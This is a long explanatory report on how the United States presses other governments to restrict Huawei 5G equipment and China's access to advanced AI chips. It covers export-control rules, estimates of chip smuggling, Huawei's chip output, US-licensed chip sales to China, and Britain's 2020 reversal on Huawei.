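# How the United States presses other countries to restrict Huawei 5G and China's access to advanced chips

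## What Washington asks for and the legal tools it uses

Since 2018 the United States has asked other governments to keep Chinese suppliers, above all Huawei, out of their mobile networks, and to help limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. These third countries are states other than the United States and China whose rules or companies affect what China can sell or buy. Some, such as Japan and the Netherlands, are close allies with their own chip industries. Others, such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, do a great deal of business with both powers. Many have agreed to one request and turned down another, partly because the requests differ in how heavily they burden the country that agrees and in how far American law can enforce them.

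### Huawei and the security case against it

Ren Zhengfei, a former engineer in the Chinese army, founded Huawei in Shenzhen in 1987. The company now has more than 200,000 employees and is one of the world's biggest suppliers of wireless network equipment. It also sells smartphones and, more recently, chips that compete in China with those of the American firm Nvidia, according to *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026).

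A mobile network has two main parts. The access network consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the network, and the core routes traffic and manages users. A government can ban a supplier from the core, which handles the most sensitive functions, and still let it sell antennas. Critics of that compromise argue that the two parts are harder to separate in fifth-generation (5G) networks, because software takes over work that dedicated hardware used to do and some of that work moves closer to the antennas.

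American officials treat Huawei and its smaller Chinese rival ZTE as high-risk vendors, meaning suppliers that a foreign state could direct. They fear that Huawei could copy traffic for Chinese intelligence or disrupt a network during a crisis, for instance through a software update. Both fears rest on Chinese law, particularly the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei denies that its equipment is used for state espionage and says it would resist an order to hand over information. In *Who's Afraid of Huawei?*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House, Taylor (2019) questioned whether it could.

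There is much less public evidence of actual incidents. The longest inspection took place in Britain, where Huawei had supplied telecom infrastructure since 2005 and a dedicated centre had evaluated its equipment since 2010. Taylor reported that British overseers had found no malicious Chinese state activity through Huawei in all that time. But in 2019 the centre's oversight board, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chairs, described serious defects in the company's software and security competence. Such defects are dangerous because an intruder can exploit them without a deliberate back door. However, intruders from any country could do this, and a ban based on a supplier's nationality does little to prevent careless coding. The British record also cannot settle the American argument, because that argument is about what Beijing might make Huawei do in the future.

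Frank (2026) reported in *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival* that, in a separate criminal case, a federal jury in Brooklyn found Huawei and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts in November 2026, after a trial of more than two months. The charges included conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud, wire fraud and sanctions violations. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from Cisco, that a worker had removed part of a T-Mobile testing robot to photograph and measure it, and that the company had misled banks about its business in Iran. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the charge that it had operated as a criminal enterprise. Huawei plans to appeal. Sentencing is due in September 2027, and the penalties could reach billions of dollars.

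The jury found Huawei guilty of commercial theft and deception. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Chinese tech giant Huawei convicted in US over Iran sanctions, espionage, fraud*, mentions espionage, but none of the counts that Sisak and Neumeister describe concerned spying for the Chinese state through a telephone network. The verdict gives governments a better reason to doubt Huawei's word, but the trial did not provide the proof of a compromised network that some have asked Washington for.

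### Four different requests

Washington's oldest request is that countries exclude Chinese vendors from their 5G networks, preferably from both the core and the access network. Telephone companies bear the cost, which varies widely. Taylor pointed out that Australia and the United States could take a hard line because their national infrastructure had been largely free of Huawei since 2012. Countries that had built their 4G networks with Huawei faced large bills and years of delay, because 5G equipment builds on the existing network. No American regulation forbids a German or Brazilian operator from buying a Huawei antenna, so Washington has to rely on persuasion for this request.

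Washington also asks third countries to prevent the diversion of advanced AI chips, the processors above the performance thresholds in US export rules. Diversion occurs when a permitted buyer passes controlled goods on to a prohibited one. US law does apply abroad in this case, and it became stricter on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, BIS cited diversion risks and now requires licences to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies.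 A Chinese firm can rent a chip in another country and use it remotely, without the chip crossing a border. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipments.

Washington asks the few governments whose countries make chipmaking equipment to block sales of certain machines to China and to restrict servicing. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. A ban on new sales doesn't affect machines already in Chinese factories, but restrictions on servicing do, because the machines need spare parts and visits from engineers.

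Finally, Washington wants buyers everywhere to avoid Huawei's AI chips and the cloud services that run on them. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) names three models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, use, store, finance or service an item knowing that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. BIS presumes that Huawei made these chips in breach of the rules, so a company outside the United States that uses one risks fines, prison terms for those responsible or the loss of access to American goods. The guidance exempts only taking a chip apart or testing it to learn what it can do.

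### Licences, the Entity List and the de minimis rule

These controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. A company must first determine whether its product falls under American jurisdiction. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that jurisdiction covers everything inside the United States, American-made goods anywhere in the world, foreign goods with enough controlled American content, and some foreign goods that contain none but are made using American technology. If the product is covered, the company must then determine whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the item, the destination, the customer and the use. Many covered sales need no licence.

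When a sale needs a licence, BIS weighs the application case by case or starts from a presumption of denial, which in practice works as a ban. Because BIS has discretion over licences, Washington can use them in bargaining. In July 2025 BIS lifted a licence requirement on chip-design software for China after Beijing agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. In August it approved the sale of two AI chips to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Third countries whose help Washington wants can see that it changes its own restrictions when it has something to gain.

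The Entity List names foreign parties to which nobody may send controlled items without a licence. BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside the United States in May 2019, and 46 more affiliates that August. From the start, it presumptively denied applications to supply them, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Adds Huawei, Its Non-US Affiliates Worldwide and Others* (2019). The affiliates included companies in the Netherlands, Singapore, Britain and Vietnam, and were listed because Huawei would otherwise probably use them to evade the restrictions, according to the official notice in the Federal Register (2019). A footnote in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020) gives the grounds for listing Huawei itself, which included alleged sanctions violations, prohibited financial services for Iran and obstruction of justice,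 but does not mention espionage through 5G networks. These grounds came from an earlier version of the indictment that the Brooklyn jury decided on in 2026.

One weakness of listing companies by name is that they can reorganise. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium. BIS never listed Honor, which resumed working with American suppliers, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates of listed companies automatically, but it suspended the rule that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

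The de minimis rule applies to foreign products that contain American parts. For most destinations, including China, such a product stays outside US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up 25% or less of its value. For a few embargoed states, such as Iran and Cuba, the limit is 10%. If a European firm builds a $100 million machine with $20 million of controlled American parts, it can sell the machine to China under the general rule without US permission, but a sale to Iran would fall under US rules.

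For some products the threshold is zero. A single American chip of a specified type brings certain kinds of chipmaking equipment under US jurisdiction when the buyer is in China, subject to exemptions. For one further class of equipment, the zero threshold does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. This exception encourages export-control alignment, in which another government adopts restrictions equivalent to the American ones, because that government's rule then applies instead of the US rule.

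### The foreign direct product rule

While the de minimis rule is based on what a product contains, the foreign direct product rule is based on how it was made. It extends US licensing to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools. According to *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a note from the law firm Wiley, the rule used to cover few products because both the American technology and the finished foreign product had to be under national security controls.

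After 2019 Huawei continued to design chips with American software and have foreign factories (foundries) produce them on American equipment. The Entity List alone did not stop the foundries from delivering these chips, because they were foreign goods. In May 2020 the U.S. Department of Commerce announced that a chip made on such equipment to Huawei's design would need a licence if the maker knew it was going to Huawei. This change led Britain to reconsider Huawei's place in its networks. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), issued that August, widened the rule again to include chips that Huawei had not designed.

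These duties extend far down the supply chain. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product (FDP) Rule as it Relates to the Entity List* (2022), a set of answers for companies, BIS confirmed that the rule binds non-American firms and covers any item that meets the criteria, semiconductor or not. If a parts maker knows that some of its components will end up in products for Huawei, but its customer will not say which ones, it needs a licence for all of them. BIS reviews applications case by case when the item can support only 4G or older networks, and presumes denial for the rest.

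Later versions of the rule apply regardless of a company's name. The advanced computing version applies based on a chip's performance and destination, and a version from December 2024 covers chipmaking equipment.

Suppose a Chinese company that is not on the Entity List wants a foundry in Taiwan to make its new AI chip. Under the advanced computing version in BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024), the steps are as follows.

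1. The company designs the chip with American software. The design file is then a direct product of that software, and because a firm with its headquarters in China developed it for making an advanced chip, sending it to Taiwan is likely to need a US licence.
2. The foundry makes the chip on a production line that includes American tools. One essential machine is enough, and testing equipment counts.
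3. The finished chip exceeds the performance threshold for advanced AI chips.
4. The foundry knows that its customer has its headquarters in China. Sending the chip back therefore needs a licence too, and so would delivering it to the same customer's office in another country.

The chip may contain no American parts, and Taiwan's government has played no role in these steps. The foundry obeys because a violation could lose it the American tools its whole business depends on. If Huawei were the customer, the Huawei version would also apply, even to a much weaker chip. Neither version would cover an ordinary chip for an unlisted Chinese company. Foundries must presume that certain advanced chips are above the threshold rather than rely on the customer's word, and the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to rebut that presumption, as Morrison Foerster explains.

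The fourth step is the weak point because the licence requirement depends on what the foundry knows, so a customer can evade it by hiding its identity behind another company.

### Why Washington still needs other governments' laws

Countries already had a forum for agreeing on export controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It succeeded the Cold War committee that kept Western technology from the Soviet bloc, and it maintains common lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why the arrangement could not be used for the new chip controls. Every member must agree before an item goes on a list, and Russia is a member. Even in favourable circumstances, an addition can take up to three years. The founding document also rules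 out measures directed against any particular state, while the American controls are openly aimed at China.

Washington therefore needs other governments to act individually under their own laws, which are narrower than U.S. law. The table shows what CSIS found in early 2025.

| Type of control | United States | Allies with chip industries |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Yes, including rules for China alone | Yes, including goods outside the Wassenaar lists, but with almost no China-wide rules |
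| Named companies | Entity List | EU states must use sanctions law; Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have more limited powers |
| Forbidden uses | Weapons, and advanced chip production in China | Mostly weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
| Services by citizens and firms | Includes support for advanced chip production in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| Goods made abroad | Foreign direct product rule | No meaningful equivalent |

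The United States and its allies disagree about services because they interpret similar rules differently. In 2022 BIS decided that helping a Chinese factory make advanced chips could amount to supporting weapons of mass destruction, so it required Americans to get a licence for such work. Allied governments do not interpret their own rules that way, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer could continue doing work for which an American needed a licence.

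The last row matters just as much because companies can avoid export controls by moving production abroad. When Japan began to require individual licences for certain chemicals bound for South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies moved production to subsidiaries there. This was legal because Japan had no rule for goods its firms made abroad.

Even so, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023 without needing new statutes. The Dutch relied on an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used a 1949 foreign trade act. CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority does not fully explain why they took so long to act, and leaves open whether poor American diplomacy or weak political will was to blame. China, meanwhile, has passed at least five laws since 2020 to build up its own economic weapons, including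 close copies of several American powers.

Washington bargains when its own rules do not apply and other governments could act but hesitate. By 2019 it was threatening to limit intelligence sharing with close allies that used Huawei, as Taylor noted. It has also used arms sales, finance for rival suppliers' equipment, tariffs, visas for foreign officials and, increasingly, licences for the AI chips that other countries want to buy. Sometimes it offers relief from an American rule. For example, after the December 2024 controls brought South Korean chipmaking equipment and advanced memory chips under US licensing, Seoul could hope for an exemption if it adopted equivalent controls.

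## Why controlling chips is thought to control AI

Washington's requests about chips rest on the idea, which researchers call compute governance, that a government can influence who develops powerful AI by controlling or monitoring access to computing power, or compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the idea. Its 19 authors, from OpenAI, universities and think tanks, had wider aims than holding back China. They wanted governments to be able to see who was building large AI systems, steer chips towards beneficial uses and enforce safety rules. The paper explains the logic of US policy better than its origin, because Washington had already restricted chip sales to China sixteen months earlier, in October 2022.

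### Why chips and not data or algorithms

Developers make an AI model by running a learning algorithm over large amounts of data on specialised chips. Using more computing power, or compute, has improved models fairly predictably. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). A finished model also needs chips to compute each answer, so a company with millions of users needs a great many. However, some specialised systems need few chips. Washington justifies its controls partly by China's military use of AI, but Sastry and colleagues concede that compute controls would probably miss small military systems.

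Chips are also easier to police than data and algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, often in a building that draws more than 100 megawatts, and only around 140 data centres of that size existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas published data and algorithms are almost free to copy. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, so they can write a threshold into a rule and check whether a product exceeds it.

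Finally, very few companies can make the best chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI processors. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using ASML's lithography machines. Belfield compared this with the nuclear trade, noting that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, while the sensitive goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list each have between 6 and 59.

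Of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, only Nvidia is American. The South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and supplies it with data. The United States can apply its export controls to some foreign manufacturers through the foreign direct product rule. But finished chips go to data centres in many countries, where American officials can't inspect warehouses or customers' records without local help. The supply chain's concentration in a few countries makes control possible, but it also gives a handful of other governments the power to weaken it.

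More recent work keeps these premises but is more doubtful about enforcement. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls work only if someone can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect diversion and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent chips. The controls themselves provide no way to do any of this. Meters built into chips might help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Chipmaking may be less concentrated by then.

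### Diversion and the estimates of smuggled chips

Chinese companies get around the controls by obtaining diverted chips, renting chips abroad, buying tools from foreign firms that fill the gap left by American ones, and switching to Chinese suppliers. Only diversion is plainly smuggling. In one case, prosecutors alleged that a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, was a front for sending Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia, and that 400 chips got through (Fortune, 2026).

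Nobody can count successful smuggling directly. The fullest estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power. Its median estimate is that smugglers brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI compute, and roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time.

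Epoch AI estimated the total number of diverted chips in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and journalists' investigations described as missing or diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that sum to allow for false allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of diversion becomes public, which gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each sells and allowed for buyers who bypass dealers, which gave a median of about 700,000.

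The estimate depends heavily on the detection rate, which is an educated guess based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two big cases account for almost nine tenths of the alleged chips, and most of the allegations had not been proved in court when the estimate appeared.

Other estimates are lower, but their ranges overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS (2025) extrapolated this distribution of possible outcomes from known cases. The analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the estimate through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI also borrowed part of its method from CNAS. Smuggling has very probably reached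 hundreds of thousands of chips, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it supplies a sixth of China's compute or half.

C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that works from public records, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry, the kind of buyers Washington worries about most.

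### Renting chips and backfilling machines

In April 2026, American rules still generally allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, so Epoch AI left rentals out of its smuggling totals. The BIS rule of November 2026 restricts these rentals, but enforcement will depend heavily on who runs the data centres.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and Washington has legal authority over those companies wherever they work. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, and the study identified no operator for another 36%. These shares are rough because the data end in 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for computing power. They still suggest that Washington would need help from another government or a company outside its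 jurisdiction to control about half of foreign capacity.

Backfilling occurs when a foreign company supplies chipmaking machines that American firms are barred from selling. For example, if American law stops a Californian firm from selling an etching machine to a Chinese factory, a Japanese competitor could sell the factory a similar one. The American firm would lose the sale with little effect on the factory. The United States negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands to prevent this, although the Congressional Research Service notes that differences in controls and licensing remain.

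The effects of the combined controls are better documented than the extent of backfilling. The Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, says American and allied equipment controls have kept SMIC, China's leading foundry, at the 7-nanometre generation of chipmaking. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips fits about twice as many.

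### How many chips Huawei can make

Chinese suppliers can also replace American ones. The most important is Huawei, which Epoch AI estimates produced 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its 2026 output equals the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia's equals that of 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the top of the estimated range.

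The Council on Foreign Relations estimated 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, even assuming that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026. Its article argues for keeping the controls, but its assumptions were generous to Huawei. The Hudson Institute, another American think tank, cites an estimate of 1% to 2% for 2026. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because the one Hudson cites measures Huawei against American production as a whole.

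Much of Huawei's output has depended on foreign parts. According to The Decoder's account of research by the firm SemiAnalysis, Huawei got around the controls to stockpile more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. The Ascend 910C, its leading chip in 2025, also contained South Korean memory. These chips are therefore only partly Chinese replacements for Nvidia's, because they depended on earlier leaks in the same controls.

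Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its foreign stockpile in 2026. Memory is now the main obstacle. SemiAnalysis had forecast that SMIC would have enough factory capacity by the end of 2025, but Chinese firms make very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggled memory would help, but even ten times the expected domestic supply in 2028 would raise Huawei's output to only about 11% of Nvidia's.

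### Do the controls speed up what they are meant to prevent?

Critics of the controls argue that they give Huawei a protected market. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, and that Nvidia's chief executive put his company's share of the Chinese market at zero. Epoch AI found that, on paper, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China. Chinese developers are also learning to use domestic chips. Meituan, a Chinese technology company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* set out to test that claim, among others.

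China wanted to replace foreign chips years before the main American controls. In 2014, Beijing set out to build a world-leading industry in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. It also restricted imports of Nvidia chips in 2025 after Washington had agreed to allow their sale, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that American sales would keep China dependent. The controls probably bring Huawei customers, but they also deny it the machines, foundries and memory it needs to serve them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

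The critics have a stronger case over a longer period. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Memory would then constrain Huawei less, although Nvidia would stay well ahead because its chips are better.

Better algorithms can also produce the same result with fewer chips, and customs officers cannot stop them at the border. Belfield wrote that the case for compute governance would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if more compute stopped producing better models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800, a chip whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the 2022 rules.

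But an American company with ten times as many chips can adopt the same method and use the computing power it saves to train a larger model or serve more people. Efficiency therefore makes it harder to keep China below any fixed level of capability, but does less to narrow the gap between the two countries. Controls can plausibly delay China and preserve an American lead, but Washington would be overpromising if it told other governments that their cooperation would permanently keep China from gaining a particular capability.

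### Washington's own sales to China

Washington has a harder time explaining the chip sales to China that it has approved itself. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed for China. By August it had approved sales of the H20 and AMD's similar MI308 in return for a share of the proceeds. On 8 December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip.

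The rule followed on 13 January 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), officials now consider H200 sales case by case. Applicants must show that the sale will not reduce production capacity for American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers. An independent tester in the United States must also check the chip. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". He also pressed staff to approve the sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

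The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, doubts that chips can be sold to China without reducing American supply. TSMC and the memory makers have more orders than they can fill, so manufacturing capacity used for China's chips would almost certainly have gone to American buyers otherwise.

Very few H200s have reached China so far. By May 2026 Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but no chips had shipped, partly because of Beijing's security concerns, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). In July Kessler told Congress there had been only "minimal exports". ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*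 (2026) reports that Beijing was granting import licences case by case, and that the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside mainland China. In November, Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Those 20,000 chips equal about 2% of Huawei's expected output for 2026. But if each of the roughly ten companies were allowed 100,000, the total would be about a million H200s, with more computing power than everything Huawei makes that year. Beijing has done more than Washington to keep the number of H200s down.

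Licensed chip sales to China undermine some American requests more than others. Licences record who buys the chips and how many, and finished chips don't give China the means to make more, so restrictions on Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines still serve a purpose. Governments that Washington asks to police chips in transit have a stronger complaint, because they must pay for inspections and risk angering Beijing to keep chips from Chinese companies, while Washington licenses some of those companies to buy powerful ones. Some former American officials also object to the sales, because Washington used to refuse to trade security decisions for commercial concessions.

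### The compute gap in 2026

Despite the leaks, the United States has far more computing power than China. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

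National shares of computing power probably overstate the gap between American and Chinese developers, because a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia. On the other hand, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* points out that H100-equivalents leave out memory and software. This omission makes Huawei's chips look better than they are.

The controls are only one cause of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would have bought fewer chips even in an open market. Beijing has also turned away some chips. The controls more clearly explain why China has not made up the difference at home, since restrictions on what foreigners may sell have left SMIC with outdated processes and Huawei short of memory.

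### How the 5G case differs

The argument against Huawei's 5G equipment concerns a supplier inside a country's own network, so none of this reasoning applies to it. With chips, the concern is what China could do with more computing power, even if no Chinese company has any role in the network of the country that the United States is asking for help.

The two kinds of restriction therefore have different costs and benefits. A country that removes Huawei pays for new equipment but gets whatever security that brings, even if its neighbours do nothing. Restricting chips or chipmaking machines means giving up sales, mainly to slow Chinese AI. The United States benefits most from that slowdown, and China's other rivals benefit whether or not they took part. The benefit shrinks if another country supplies China instead. China can also retaliate, and it has already imposed export controls on gallium,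 germanium and rare earth magnets in response to American measures.

A government can therefore accept the whole case for compute governance and still decline to act on it, because it would bear the burden while others got most of the benefit. On 5G, a government that believed the American warnings would have its own reason to act, and the argument is more about whether the threat is real and who pays for the new antennas. But chips also give Washington something to offer, because many of the governments it presses want Nvidia's processors for their own data centres.

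## Huawei in European networks: Britain's reversal, Germany's delay and the EU proposal

Europe was the largest test of Washington's request to restrict Huawei 5G equipment. Most European governments are American allies, and many European telephone companies had built 4G networks with Huawei equipment. The two suppliers best placed to replace Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia, are Swedish and Finnish. Governments still responded very differently. Britain admitted Huawei on restrictive terms in January 2020 and ordered its removal less than six months later. Sweden banned it that October. Germany has so far required only a partial removal, and in late 2026 EU governments weakened a proposal that would have moved much of the decision to Brussels.

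### The American campaign of 2018 to 2020

American officials at first pressed allies one at a time. In March 2019 Richard Grenell, the US ambassador in Berlin, wrote to the German economics minister that the United States would share less intelligence with Germany if Huawei helped build its 5G network. Britain received similar warnings. The threat was awkward to carry out because the United States also relies on intelligence its allies collect. There is no public evidence that it cut off intelligence to any European government over Huawei.

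In May 2019 the Czech government hosted officials from about 30 countries at a conference on 5G security. The chair's closing statement, known as the Prague Proposals, recommended that governments consider whether a foreign state could influence a supplier, as well as the technical quality of its products. The statement was not binding and did not mention Huawei or China. But it helped Washington, because a government that accepted the Prague criteria could exclude Huawei without finding a back door in its equipment.

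The EU took a similar line in January 2020 with its 5G toolbox, which advised member states to assess how risky each supplier was and to restrict high-risk vendors in sensitive parts of the network. The toolbox did not ban Huawei and left the decisions to national governments. Fortune (2020) reported that the EU also proposed stricter screening of foreign investment in 5G and possible anti-dumping duties on subsidised companies.

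Washington's own programme, the Clean Network, grew out of an April 2020 rule that 5G traffic entering or leaving American diplomatic buildings had to avoid untrusted suppliers. In August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo expanded the programme to cover telephone carriers, app stores, apps, cloud services and undersea cables, according to the US State Department. Most of the members that Washington advertised had nevertheless joined because of 5G.

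Joining the Clean Network, which had no treaty, committed a government to very little. Some governments, many of them in central and eastern Europe, signed joint declarations with Washington that repeated the Prague criteria. Companies made a somewhat more concrete promise. According to *Expanded Clean Network initiative safeguards data*, an American government article from late 2020, telephone companies joined by committing to use trustworthy equipment. At the time, Pompeo counted 53 countries and territories and 180 companies as members.

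The Clean Network's final claimed membership was nearly 60 countries and more than 200 companies, including 26 of the 27 EU members and 27 of the 30 NATO allies. These figures come from *Members of the clean network*, a page that promotes the work of Keith Krach, the State Department official who ran the programme. Only one EU country was missing, so the list must have included at least one of Germany and Spain. Both still had Huawei in their networks in 2026, so the figures cannot mean that 26 EU governments had agreed to remove it. The count makes more sense if Washington treated adoption of the EU toolbox as membership. *State Department’s 5G Clean Network Club Gains Members Quickly* lists the toolbox and the Prague Proposals among the standards on which the Clean Network was based.

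### Britain's first answer

Britain first reviewed its telecom suppliers at length. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led the technical analysis, and the accounting firm KPMG studied the economics, according to government evidence to Parliament. On 28 January 2020 the government barred high-risk vendors from the core and other sensitive parts of 5G networks and limited them to 35% of the access network by 2023.

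The cap was meant to stop operators depending too heavily on one risky supplier. The NCSC also let operators use a high-risk vendor's equipment only if the NCSC had designed and overseen a plan for managing that vendor's risks, a condition that later mattered more than the cap. Only Huawei had such a plan, which relied on the existing evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. The centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary but worked under NCSC direction.

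Britain chose this compromise after more than a year of American warnings, so diplomatic pressure alone had failed to keep Huawei out. The government knew that Washington opposed any role for Huawei and that intelligence sharing might suffer, but concluded that it could manage the risk.

### How the American chip rule upset the British plan

The NCSC had already taken the Entity List into account when it gave its January advice. According to its later summary of the effects of the US sanctions, many of Huawei's parts contained too little American technology to need a licence. Huawei had also stockpiled components before the listing and replaced others with chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. The Banbury centre began to examine the modified products in December 2019, and the NCSC expected to cope with the extra work.

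On 15 May 2020 the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chips made to Huawei's designs, which affected the British plan.

The Banbury centre was part of Huawei UK, which was on the Entity List, so Huawei might need an American licence to send its own inspectors there the designs or software they needed to do their job. The NCSC hoped to solve this problem by moving the centre into a separate company.

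The other problem was that Huawei could no longer count on the processors it had designed its products around. The NCSC considered how Huawei might continue to supply British operators. Huawei could break American law, but it said it would not, and Britain would not have accepted equipment supplied that way. Washington could also relax the rule, but the NCSC thought that unlikely.

Huawei could also redesign its products around standard processors from other companies. The NCSC considered this dangerous, because engineers normally choose the hardware at the start of a design and Huawei's record in software gave little confidence that it could make the change safely. The NCSC also warned that the United States could easily block this option, as BIS did that August.

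The last possibility was for Huawei or a partner to make chips without American technology. The NCSC called this "a truly Herculean task" that would normally take decades. Even if it succeeded, Huawei would have built its equipment in a hurry with unfamiliar tools. The inspectors in Britain, already short of qualified staff, would have had to assess those tools as well as the products.

The NCSC expected the rule to disrupt Huawei's supplies within three to 12 months. Huawei offered to set aside enough stock to meet two British operators' needs for five years, but that did not solve the inspection problem. The NCSC concluded that the risk justified keeping all equipment affected by the rule out of Britain, but it feared that a complete and immediate exclusion would leave networks dependent on too few suppliers.

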